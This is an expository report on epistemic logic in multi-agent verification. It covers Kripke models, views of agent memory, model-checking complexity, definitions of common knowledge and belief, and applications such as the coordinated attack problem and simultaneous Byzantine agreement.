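# Common knowledge in multi-agent verification: definition, finite models and the cost of model checking

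## How can a program check what agents know?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge. It provides formal languages for writing sentences such as "agent 1 knows that the message has arrived", and rules that determine when those sentences are true. Philosophers developed it from the 1960s on, following the work of Jaakko Hintikka. In the 1980s computer scientists began using it to reason about distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate while each has only partial information about the system. In this field, an agent is any process, person or program whose information about a system someone wants to model. Multi-agent verification means using a program to check that a system of such agents meets its specification.

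A specification may cover what agents know as well as what happens. In *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2015) give the example of two trains that share a tunnel with room for only one, while a controller sets the signals at both ends. The designer wants the trains never to meet, and also wants train 1 to know, whenever it is in the tunnel, that train 2 is not. Such requirements can nest, since one agent may know something about what another knows. The extreme case is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A program can check these requirements only once "knows" has been defined.

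### Possible worlds

The usual definition of knowledge uses possible worlds, the different ways things might be. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every world consistent with the agent's information.

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a job interview for which Alice and Bob have agreed to meet in a coffeehouse at noon. At ten to twelve, each knows whether he or she will be on time but not whether the other will. There are therefore four possible worlds: both are on time, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Suppose both are. Alice cannot tell this world from the one in which only she is on time, so she knows that she will be on time but not whether Bob will. Bob cannot tell the actual world from the one in which only he is on time. In both of those worlds, Alice knows whether she will be on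 time, so Bob knows that she knows this, although he does not know the answer himself.

The model must include the fourth world, in which both are late, even though Alice and Bob can each rule it out. Alice thinks it possible that only she is on time, and in that world Bob could not rule out that both are late. Without the fourth world, the model would give wrong answers about what Alice knows about Bob's knowledge.

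A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes this precise. It consists of a set of worlds, one accessibility relation per agent, and a record of which atomic facts hold at each world. For knowledge the relation is usually an equivalence relation: every world has a link to itself, links run both ways, and if an agent cannot tell w from v or v from u, then the agent cannot tell w from u either. Such a relation links the worlds in which the agent has the same information, and it then goes by the name of indistinguishability relation, written ∼_i for agent i. The operator K_i, "agent i knows that", has this definition:

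K_i φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w ∼_i v.

Two worlds in a model can share the same plain facts but differ in what agents know, so a list of those facts is not enough to identify a world. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, describes a model with three worlds, s, t and u, and one fact p, "it is sunny in San Francisco", which is true at s and u and false at t. Agent 1 cannot tell s from t, and agent 2 cannot tell s from u. Although it is sunny at both s and u, agent 1 knows this only at u. At s, agent 2 therefore knows that it is sunny but does not know whether agent 1 knows.

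Agents in a Kripke model are idealised: they know every logical consequence of what they know, so an agent that sees a large number also knows its prime factors. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that much of cryptography is useful only because real intruders cannot compute such factors in reasonable time. In verification, K_i φ is best read as "the information that has reached agent i implies φ", whether or not the agent ever works it out. On that reading, the idealisation matters little in the train example, but an analysis of an encrypted protocol has to model the limits on computation in some other way.

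### Systems that run over time

A Kripke model by itself is a snapshot, whereas what a program or a person knows changes as a system runs. Verification therefore usually starts from an environment. In the definition that Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden use in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, an environment has a set of states, some of which are initial, and a transition relation that lists which state can follow which at the next tick of the clock. Each agent has an observation function, which gives what the agent sees in each state. There is again a record of which facts hold where. A run is an infinite execution that begins in an initial state, a trace is a finite one, and a point is a run together with a time, in other words one moment in one particular execution. (Their definition also includes a fairness condition, which restricts the runs to infinite executions that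 visit certain states again and again. The examples below do not need it.)

Van der Meyden's lecture *Dynamics of Common Knowledge* describes an environment with three states. A sender can send one message, and the channel delivers it either immediately or one tick late. In state w the sender has not yet sent the message, in t the message is in transit, and in d it has arrived. From w the system can stay in w, go to t, or go to d. State t leads to d, and d leads only to itself. The sender sees only whether the message has gone out, so it can't tell t from d. The receiver sees only whether the message has arrived, so it can't tell w from t. In the trace w d d, for example, the message goes out and arrives at the first tick, and nothing happens at the second.

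Temporal logic has operators for describing such executions. X φ ("next") means that φ holds one tick from now. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later time, and φ holds at every moment before then. Two more operators are abbreviations defined from these. F φ means that φ holds now or later, and G φ means that φ holds from now on.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for specifying programs in 1977, a formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. In computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981, a formula is true or false of a state, from which many futures may branch. Vardi explains in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* that a system generates a set of computations under the linear view of time and a tree of computations under the branching view. Every temporal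 operator in CTL carries a path quantifier, either A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". EF φ means that at least one path from the present state leads to a state where φ holds, and AG φ means that φ holds at every state on every path from the present state.

In the message system, "eventually the message arrives" is false on the run where the sender waits forever, so the system fails this LTL formula. Yet EF "the message has arrived" is true at every state of that run, because the sender could still send. The CTL formula AG EF "the message has arrived" says that delivery always remains possible. LTL cannot express this, because its formulas describe one run at a time. In *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, Emerson and Halpern (1986) judged linear time generally adequate for verifying existing concurrent programs, where the aim is mostly to show that properties hold on all executions.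 They thought branching time was necessary when a specification must guarantee that alternatives exist. Their language, CTL*, allows a path quantifier in front of any linear-time formula, so it contains both logics.

Adding the operators K_i to any of these languages gives a temporal epistemic logic. The requirement on the trains becomes AG (train 1 is in the tunnel → K_1 ¬(train 2 is in the tunnel)).

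### How much an agent remembers

An agent's knowledge depends partly on how much it can use its earlier observations, which the environment does not specify. A view specifies this by giving each agent a local state at every point. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. We consider four views below.

- Under the observational view, the local state is the agent's current observation and nothing else.
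- Under the clock view, it is the current observation and the time.
- Under synchronous perfect recall, it is the whole sequence of observations so far, one for each tick.
- Under asynchronous perfect recall, it is that same sequence with consecutive repetitions merged, so that a step which leaves the observation unchanged goes unnoticed.

K_i φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point, on any run, that agent i cannot distinguish from the original point.

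In the trace w d d, the sender knows that the message has arrived if it has synchronous perfect recall. Its record is then "unsent, sent, sent", which fits only the traces w d d and w t d, and the message has arrived by the end of both. Under the observational view, the sender has only "sent", which also fits state t, where the message has not arrived, so the sender does not know. Adding a clock does not change this, because the trace w w t takes the same time and ends with the same observation. With asynchronous recall the sender does not know either, because the trace w t leaves the same merged record, "unsent, sent".

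The sender's conclusion depends on knowing that the channel is never more than one tick late. All four views assume that agents have this kind of knowledge. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) explicitly assumes that the agents have common knowledge of the system's definition, including where it starts.

In a slightly larger system, all four views differ. A pump starts either on mains power, with a green lamp, or on battery, with an amber lamp. The lamp turns red at tick 1 and stays red. The tank is full from tick 2 on. An agent sees only the lamp. Suppose the pump started on mains and two ticks have passed.

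| View | What the agent has to go on | Knows that the tank is full? | Knows that the pump is on mains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | red | no | no |
| Clock | red, tick 2 | yes | no |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | green, red | no | yes |
| Synchronous perfect recall | green, red, red | yes | yes |

With the clock, the agent can work out that the tank has had time to fill, but it does not remember the colour of the first lamp. With asynchronous recall, it remembers the green lamp but cannot tell whether the red one has been on for one tick or ten. Neither view is stronger than the other. Synchronous perfect recall gives at least as much knowledge of the current state as either.

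Which view is right depends on the purpose. Engelhardt and colleagues regard perfect recall as most appropriate for security analysis and for designing protocols that make the best use of information. An eavesdropper may keep a log of everything. The observational and clock views are closer to how people build systems, with limited memory.

### Model checking and satisfiability

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a given system satisfies a given formula. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given formula holds in at least one model. The formula K_1 p ∧ ¬K_2 p is satisfiable, since in some models agent 1 knows p and agent 2 does not. Whether a particular protocol keeps p from agent 2 is a model-checking question, which the formula's satisfiability does not settle. The formula K_1 p ∧ ¬p holds in no model with indistinguishability relations, because each world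 has a link to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true.

Early attempts at automatic verification resembled satisfiability checking. Researchers wrote axioms for the system and tried to derive the specification from them. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, this approach attracted little interest for concrete systems, partly because of the complexity of the logics. Halpern and Vardi suggested in the early 1990s that model checking might suit knowledge better. The first such work that Lomuscio and Penczek know of is by van der Meyden and Shilov, from 1999.

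A program can check a formula on a finite Kripke model by working through its subformulas from smallest to largest, marking whether each one is true at each world. By the time it reaches K_i φ (agent i knows φ), it has already marked φ at every world. It then marks K_i φ true at a world exactly when φ is true at all the worlds that agent i cannot distinguish from that one.

An environment is harder to check because it represents a much larger model. The message system has three states but infinitely many traces, and under perfect recall each trace is a separate world. Van der Meyden shows that for formulas about knowledge alone, a program using the observational view can treat the reachable states as the worlds. The other views require a finite substitute for the infinite model, and one may not exist. This step accounts for much of the computation needed to verify knowledge, and it is especially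 demanding under perfect recall.

### The scale of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the system and the formula together. Six of its terms recur in this report.

- A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.
- It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long the computation takes.
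- It is in EXPTIME if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of the input size.
- It is in k-EXPSPACE if the memory needed stays within a tower of k exponentials, such as 2^(2^n) for k = 2, where n is a fixed power of the input size.
- It is non-elementary if no tower of fixed height is enough, however tall.
- It is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

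A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Model checking is in P for CTL and PSPACE-complete for LTL. These results are a baseline for judging how adding knowledge operators changes the complexity of model checking.

The towers grow very fast. Starting from 4, one exponential gives 16, two give 65,536, and three give a number with 19,729 digits. But these are worst-case bounds. Schmitz (2013), in *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary*, notes that people also consider non-elementary problems for practical applications, and mentions MONA, a working tool for one non-elementary logic.

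## What is common knowledge, and how is it defined?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone can know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that no one else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

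These extra levels affect what people can work out. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this with the muddy children puzzle. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except his or her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that his or her own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer simultaneously. The first k − 1 times they all answer no, and the next time the muddy ones answer yes.

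Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Alice sees Bob's mud and knows he might be the only one. If he were, he would see no mud and answer yes to the first question. When he answers no, Alice concludes that she is muddy too, and Bob reasons the same way about her.

Alice and Bob could both see mud before their father spoke, but Halpern and Moses prove that without his announcement the children would keep answering no forever. Before he spoke, Alice thought Bob might see only clean foreheads, so she did not know that he knew anyone was muddy. With k muddy children, "someone is muddy" is still true before the announcement when preceded by k − 1 repetitions of "everyone knows that", but the children need k repetitions to work out that they are muddy. Because the father speaks in front of all of them, the statement becomes true for any number of repetitions.

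### Three definitions

For a finite group G of agents, E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ. It is the conjunction of the formulas K_i φ for all members i. Write E_G^2 φ for E_G E_G φ, and so on for higher powers. The iterated definition of common knowledge is then

C_G φ = E_G φ ∧ E_G^2 φ ∧ E_G^3 φ ∧ …

The right-hand side is infinitely long, but a formula must be finite, so a language with the operators K_i needs C_G as an extra operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the first mathematical analysis of the concept was a 1967 report by Morris Friedell, and the first full philosophical analysis was David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how people coordinate on a practice by each expecting the others to follow it. He usually gets the credit for the infinite hierarchy, although his official definition was a finite set of conditions that generate it.

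Under the reachability definition, C_G φ is true at a world w of a Kripke model if φ is true at w and at every world reachable from w by a finite chain of indistinguishability links. Each link in the chain may belong to any member of G. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) defines the operator this way. One reachable world where φ fails is enough to refute C_G φ. The dual, ¬C_G ¬φ, means that φ is true at at least one reachable world.

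The economist Robert Aumann gave an equivalent definition in 1976. Each agent's indistinguishability relation divides the worlds into cells, and the agent can tell which cell it is in but not which world within the cell. Aumann took the finest division of the worlds that never splits any agent's cell. A fact is common knowledge at w if it is true at every world in w's cell of this division. That cell contains exactly the worlds reachable from w.

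The fixed-point definition is circular on purpose: φ is common knowledge when φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed the idea informally in 1977, and the logician Jon Barwise made it precise in 1988. In symbols,

C_G φ = νp.(φ ∧ E_G p).

Here p stands for a set of worlds. For any set X, the expression in brackets gives the worlds where φ is true and everyone knows that the actual world is in X. If the result is X itself, then X is a fixed point. Enlarging X never makes the result smaller, so the operation has a greatest fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, and ν denotes it. The definition specifies the greatest fixed point because the empty set is always a fixed point too.

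Halpern and Moses think that this definition best matches how common knowledge arises. After the announcement, the muddy children are in a situation in which every child knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in this situation. They do not learn infinitely many facts one by one.

### A row of five worlds

Suppose a counter shows a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives five worlds in a row. Agent 1 sees half the number, rounded down, so it cannot tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. Agent 2 sees half the number, rounded up, so it cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. Let p be "the counter is below 4", which is false only at world 4.

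E p is true at the worlds from which every link of either agent leads to a world where p is true. Replacing p with E p in this rule gives the worlds where E E p is true, and so on.

| Formula | Worlds where it is true | Why the next world drops out |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0, 1, 2, 3 | the counter is at 4 |
| E p | 0, 1, 2 | at 3, agent 2 cannot rule out 4 |
| E E p | 0, 1 | at 2, agent 1 cannot rule out 3 |
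| E E E p | 0 | at 1, agent 2 cannot rule out 2 |
| E E E E p | none | at 0, agent 1 cannot rule out 1 |

No world remains after the fourth round, so C p is false at every world. The reachability definition gives the same answer without computing any levels. Agent 1 links world 0 to world 1, agent 2 links 1 to 2, agent 1 links 2 to 3, and agent 2 links 3 to 4, where p is false. The links run both ways, so world 4 is reachable from every world and C p is false at all five.

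At world 0 both agents know that the counter is at most 1, but p is still not common knowledge. Whether a formula with four alternating knowledge operators is true at world 0 depends on which agent comes first. K_1 K_2 K_1 K_2 p is false, because the chain just described is a counterexample. K_2 K_1 K_2 K_1 p is true, because agent 2 knows at world 0 that the counter is at 0, and the remaining three operators lead no further than world 3.

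A small change in what the agents see can make p common knowledge. If agent 2 could tell world 3 from world 4, world 4 would no longer be reachable from the others, and C p would be true at worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3.

### Why the definitions agree

The three definitions agree on every Kripke model with indistinguishability relations, finite or infinite. The group needs to be finite only so that E_G φ is an ordinary formula. The proof first shows that the infinite conjunction is equivalent to the reachability definition, and then that the reachability definition is equivalent to the greatest fixed point.

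E_G^k φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that a chain of k links can reach from w. For k = 1, this is the definition of E_G. Suppose it holds for k. E_G^(k+1) φ is true at w exactly when E_G^k φ is true at every world one link from w, which means that φ is true at every world k links from those, and so k + 1 links from w. The infinite conjunction is therefore true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that a chain of one or more links can reach from w. These worlds include w, since each world has a link to itself, so this is the reachability definition.

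Let R be the set of worlds from which every reachable world satisfies φ. A world belongs to R exactly when φ is true there and all the worlds one link away belong to R, because any chain leaving a world first passes through one of them. So R is a fixed point. It is also the greatest fixed point, because it contains every other one. Suppose X is a fixed point and w belongs to X. Then φ is true at w, and every world one link from w is in X. The same applies to each of those worlds, and so on along any chain. Hence φ is true at every world reachable from w, so w belongs to R.

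### The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule

To prove things about common knowledge, one needs principles of finite length. Halpern and Moses give two:

- **Fixed-point axiom:** C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).
- **Induction rule:** from φ → E_G(φ ∧ ψ), infer φ → C_G ψ.

The axiom is mainly useful for drawing conclusions from common knowledge. If φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows φ and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. Applying the axiom again inside "everyone knows" shows that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on to any level. The axiom helps little in establishing common knowledge, because its right-hand side already contains C_G φ. An operator that was false everywhere would also satisfy the axiom.

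The induction rule can establish common knowledge in a finite number of steps. Its premise is that whenever φ is true, everyone knows both φ and ψ. This must hold at every world of the model, not only at the actual one. Then, wherever φ is true, everyone also knows that everyone knows φ and ψ, and so on, so ψ is common knowledge. The rule also implies that common knowledge is the greatest fixed point, since any other solution of the equation meets the premise and therefore implies C_G φ.

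For the muddy children, φ can be "the father has announced to all of us together that someone is muddy", and ψ can be "someone is muddy". If he had told each child privately, without the others noticing, φ would have been false, and Halpern and Moses point out that the information would not have helped them. In the five-world row, C p cannot be derived by taking φ to be "the counter is at most 2", because the premise fails at world 2. Everyone knows p whenever the counter is at most 2, but at world 2 agent 1 cannot rule out 3, so not everyone knows that the counter is at most 2.

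Lewis's conditions follow a similar pattern. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) restates them as requiring a state of affairs W that everyone has reason to believe holds. W must indicate to everyone both the fact in question and that everyone has reason to believe W. A public announcement is a typical W. Lewis needed extra assumptions about how people reason to derive the infinite hierarchy from these conditions, and Namachivayam complains that he was rather opaque about them.

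### Mutual and distributed knowledge

Knowledge to a fixed level, E_G^k φ, is often called mutual knowledge of level k. No fixed level is equivalent to common knowledge in every model. For example, in a row of worlds from 0 to n, with p false only at n, E^k p is true at world 0 for every k below n, but C p is false there. In any finite model, some level coincides with common knowledge, because each round of computing successive levels either removes a world or changes nothing, and after a round that changes nothing, no later round changes anything. That level differs from model to model, so a designer cannot replace C_G in a specification with a fixed number of E_G's.

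Distributed knowledge, D_G φ, is what someone with all the members' information would know. It is true at w if φ is true at every world that no member can distinguish from w. When the counter is at 2, agent 1 has narrowed it down to 2 or 3 and agent 2 to 1 or 2. Neither knows the number, but they have distributed knowledge that it is 2. At world 3, agent 2 does not know p, but p is distributed knowledge because agent 1 knows it. Common knowledge implies knowledge at every level, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that all these kinds of knowledge are equivalent if the processors share a single memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents. They differ when each processor has its own memory.

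### Common belief

Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. To model them, logicians drop the requirement that each world has a link to itself. The usual conditions, called KD45, are that every world has at least one outgoing link for each agent, that each agent's links are transitive, and that if an agent's links lead from w to both u and v, then one leads from u to v. An agent's beliefs are then consistent, and the agent is right about what it does and does not believe. A fact is common belief at w if it is true at the end of every chain of one or more links from w, even if it is false at w itself.

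Common knowledge has the same basic logical properties as the knowledge of a single agent, because reachability is an equivalence relation. For instance, if a fact is not common knowledge, then it is common knowledge that the fact is not common knowledge. Common belief lacks this property. For example, agent 1 may believe that a meeting is off and that this is common belief, while agent 2 believes that the meeting is on and that this is common belief. Then it is not common belief that the meeting is off, but agent 1 believes that it is, so the absence of common belief is not itself common belief.

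Researchers already knew that common belief, like individual belief, is consistent and that whatever is common belief is commonly believed to be so. The logic with just these two properties, KD4, is incomplete because common belief also obeys the principle C(Cφ → φ), where C now stands for common belief. That is, the group commonly believes that its common beliefs are true, even if they aren't. The principle holds because under KD45 any world at the end of a link has a link to itself. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2025) credits this observation to Giacomo Bonanno. The observation left open whether adding the principle to KD4 gives the whole logic of common belief. Ågotnes showed that exactly one more principle is needed.

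The missing principle depends on the number of agents. With two agents, if three worlds are reachable from w, then some world reachable from w leads to two of the three. The chains to the three worlds start with three links, so at least two of these links belong to the same agent. The third KD45 condition then provides a link from the end of one to the end of the other. With three agents, the first links could belong to three different agents and the argument fails, but a version with four worlds holds. Ågotnes proved that KD4 plus these two principles is a complete logic of common belief for each fixed number of agents from two upwards. His language has no operator except C for the whole group. Earlier axiom systems also determined common belief completely, but through principles about individual belief, which obscured the properties of common belief itself.

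Lewis's concept was closer to common belief than to common knowledge. He defined it in terms of reasons to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later admission that the term "common knowledge" was unfortunate, because what it describes may not be knowledge, or even true.

### Where the definitions part

In a Kripke model, an agent that knows each of infinitely many facts also knows all of them together, because they are all true at every linked world. Without this property, the infinite-conjunction definition of common knowledge can be weaker than the greatest-fixed-point definition. Barwise gave examples of this, and topological models provide others. Van Benthem and Sarenac, in *The Geometry of Knowledge*, recommend these models partly because they distinguish more finely between kinds of common knowledge.

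A topological model gives each agent a family of open sets of worlds, which can be thought of as the pieces of evidence the agent might obtain. K_i φ is true at a world x if agent i has an open set that contains x and φ is true at every world in that set. In other words, the agent could get evidence that is correct at x and guarantees φ. In *Common Knowledge Always, Forever*, Diéguez and Férnandez-Duque (2026) state that, under the fixed-point definition, C φ is true at x if some set that is open for every agent contains x and φ is true at every world in that set.

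The two definitions differ in the following example, which uses rows like the one above. For every n ≥ 1, take a row of worlds from 0 to n, with p false only at n. Add a world x where p is true. Within the rows, the agents' evidence is as before. At x, each agent's evidence can exclude any finite number of rows but never infinitely many, so every open set that contains x also contains the starting worlds of all but finitely many rows.

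Every level E^k p is true at x. For a given k, only the short rows could make E^k p false at x, and each agent can obtain evidence that excludes them. But the fixed-point version of C p is false at x. A set that contains x and is open for both agents must include the start of some row. It must then include the second world in that row, which agent 1 cannot tell from the first, the third, which agent 2 cannot tell from the second, and so on to the end of the row, where p fails.

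The agents have evidence for each level, but no single piece of evidence covers all the levels. Similarly, Namachivayam points out that each person may have a different reason for each level and no method of combining them, so his logic requires the fixed point separately. In a Kripke model, agents with evidence for each level always have a single piece of evidence that covers them all, because every world has a smallest open set around it for each agent, and that set works for every level.

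For variants of common knowledge that involve time, the fixed-point definition can differ from the infinite conjunction of all finite levels of knowledge, even in ordinary systems of runs. Halpern and Moses consider a variant in which "everyone knows" becomes "each member knows at some time during the run". They imagine two generals who can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. In one run, every message arrives and the generals acknowledge each other's acknowledgements for ever. Each delivery adds a level of knowledge that general A favours an attack, so every finite level is eventually reached, but the levels never all hold at the same time. Halpern and Moses prove that the fixed-point version is false throughout this run. They adopted the fixed-point definition for such variants because it preserves the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule.

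## Why would a specification ask for common knowledge?

A specification that requires agents to act at the same time also requires common knowledge, whether or not it contains the operator C_G. Some communication systems cannot provide common knowledge.

### The coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses show this with the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

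Suppose general A sends general B the message "let's attack at dawn" and it arrives. B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, and A will not risk attacking alone. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge and leaves the sender of the latest message unsure whether it arrived.

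No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose a protocol worked, and let n be the smallest number of deliveries after which the generals attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack too, without having received it. The generals would therefore attack after n − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of n. Nor can n be zero, because B would not know of the plan.

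Halpern and Moses explain this result through common knowledge. Take any protocol under which the generals never attack separately, and let ψ be "both generals are attacking". A general's actions depend only on his own history and clock. If A attacks at some point, he also attacks at every point he cannot distinguish from it, and since the generals never attack separately, B attacks at those points too. So whenever ψ is true, A knows ψ, and by the same argument so does B. The induction rule then gives ψ → C ψ, which means that whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

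The link holds for simultaneous events in general. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider events, one per agent, that show up in the agents' local states and always occur together. They prove that whenever these events occur, their occurrence is common knowledge. Conversely, when a fact becomes common knowledge, all the agents come to know this at the same moment.

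### Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Halpern and Moses call communication unreliable if it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and if an agent that receives nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else received anything in that time. They prove that messages in such a system do not affect what is common knowledge. If two runs have the same starting conditions and clock readings, and no message arrives before time t in one of them, then the same facts are common knowledge at t in both.

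The proof uses the lemma that if even one member of the group has the same history at two points, the same facts are common knowledge at both. This holds because when a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, and a member's knowledge depends only on that member's history. The rest of the proof removes messages from the end of the run.

1. Take a run in which k + 1 messages arrive before t, and let j be an agent that receives the last one.
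2. Choose a member i of the group other than j. Since i receives nothing after that moment, i cannot rule out a run that is the same until then but in which the last message does not reach j.
3. At time t, agent i has the same history in both runs. By the lemma, the same facts are common knowledge in both.
4. At most k messages arrive in the new run. Repeating the argument leads to a run in which none arrive, where every member has the same history as in the silent run.

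If no message arrives, the generals do not attack, so it is not common knowledge that they are attacking. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in any other run either, so under a correct protocol they never attack. The theorem allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

The same proof works if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long, since the proof uses only the condition about agents that receive nothing. If the generals needed only a high probability that both attack, a protocol could achieve that under suitable assumptions about the messenger.

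### One message, at most one tick late

A time limit on delivery is not enough alone to produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. If R2 sends a message that does not mention the time, it must wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it, and each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge needs infinitely many levels, so it never arises. Fagin and colleagues point out that this is true even if ε is a nanosecond.

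Van der Meyden's message system from the first section has the same difficulty with discrete time. The message is unsent in state w, in transit in t, and delivered in d. The sender cannot tell t from d, and the receiver cannot tell w from t. If both have synchronous perfect recall, the seven traces of length 4 form a chain.

| Trace | Message sent | Message arrives | Agent that cannot tell this trace from the next |
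|---|---|---|---|
| wddd | tick 1 | tick 1 | sender |
| wtdd | tick 1 | tick 2 | receiver |
| wwdd | tick 2 | tick 2 | sender |
| wwtd | tick 2 | tick 3 | receiver |
| wwwd | tick 3 | tick 3 | sender |
| wwwt | tick 3 | not yet | receiver |
| wwww | not yet | not yet | |

Let p be "the message has arrived", and let K_s and K_r stand for "the sender knows that" and "the receiver knows that". Then p is true at the first five traces in the chain. K_s p is true only at the first four, because at wwwd the sender cannot rule out wwwt. K_r K_s p is true only at the first three, because at wwtd the receiver cannot rule out wwwd. By the same reasoning, K_s K_r K_s p is true only at the first two, and K_r K_s K_r K_s p, or (K_r K_s)² p for short, is true only at wddd. Adding another K_s gives a formula that is true at no trace in the chain, because the sender cannot tell wddd from wtdd. So (K_r K_s)³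 p is also false at every trace in the chain.

C p is false at all seven traces, since the chain connects each of them to wwww. Waiting longer does not make C p true, because each further tick adds one level of K_r K_s at the top of the chain but also lengthens the chain, and there is always a trace at the bottom in which the sender has sent nothing.

Uncertainty about the delivery time prevents common knowledge here, and delay alone would not. If every message took exactly one tick, its arrival would be common knowledge as soon as it arrived. Putting the sending time in the message also works here, because both agents count the same ticks. The receiver could then tell wtdd from wwdd, so the only other trace reachable from wddd would be wtdd. The message has arrived in both traces, so C p would be true.

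Common knowledge can be unattainable even when it requires only finitely many levels of knowledge. *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems* (Fischer and Immerman, 1985) proves that if some agent has only r possible local states, a fact is common knowledge if it holds under every sequence of 2r − 1 knowledge operators. Fagin and colleagues note that the impossibility results also apply to finite-state systems, so some finite level is unattainable in those systems.

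Common knowledge can also be unattainable when there are no messages. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, describe an alarm clock with one button that turns the alarm off and another that toggles it. A human presses the buttons but cannot see whether the alarm is on, and in the morning it may be either on or off. An AI assistant sees whether it is on, but not which button the human pressed. It never becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off, however often the human presses "off". For example, if the alarm was on before a single press of "off", the assistant cannot tell whether the human turned it off or toggled it. A human who had toggled it would not know whether it was on, so the assistant does not know that the human knows it is off.

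### Agreement among processors that may crash

Common knowledge is easier to attain when agents share a clock and messages arrive within fixed rounds. Simultaneous Byzantine agreement is a specification for such systems when their processors may fail. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) mentions the fair release of stock market information and the coordination of actuators in an aircraft as applications.

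In the version that Moses (1986) gives in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, each of n processors starts with the value 0 or 1, and at most t of them are faulty. There are four requirements:

- every nonfaulty processor irreversibly decides on a value;
- they all decide on the same value;
- they all decide in the same round;
- if all the processors start with the same value, they decide on that one.

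None of these mentions knowledge, but Moses and Cynthia Dwork proved that when the processors decide on a value, it must be common knowledge among those still running that at least one processor started with it. Their analysis covers crashes, where a processor sends only some of its messages in the round when it crashes and none afterwards.

Suppose every processor sends everything it knows to all the others in each round. If none crashes, they all know every starting value after one round. They can't decide yet, because a processor that crashes may send its message to only some of the others, so a processor that has received every message can't know that the others have too.

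The processors need common knowledge that there has been a clean round, one in which no processor crashed. After such a round, all the processors still running have the same information about the starting values. Each crash can spoil only one round, so t + 1 rounds must include a clean one, and by then this is common knowledge.

Crashes can let the processors decide sooner. Suppose there are ten processors and at most t = 3 can crash. If none do, the processors must wait until the end of round 4. If three crash in round 1 before sending anything, the others see that no more crashes are possible, so round 2 must be clean and they can decide at the end of it. Extra crashes in the same round are "wasted", since they do not delay the first clean round. In general, if the running processors' combined information shows that at least k + j processors had crashed by the end of some round k, they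 can decide at the end of round t + 1 − j.

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, Dwork and Moses (1986) derived a protocol that decides as early as possible in every run. According to Moses, no earlier protocol for the problem ever stopped before the end of round t + 1.

Van der Meyden writes the solution as a knowledge-based program, whose tests are formulas about knowledge. An agent waits until it believes there is common belief that somebody started with a particular value. It then decides on the smallest such value. The common belief is among the nonfaulty agents, and an agent may not know whether it is one of them, so "agent i believes φ" here means that i knows φ is true if i is nonfaulty.

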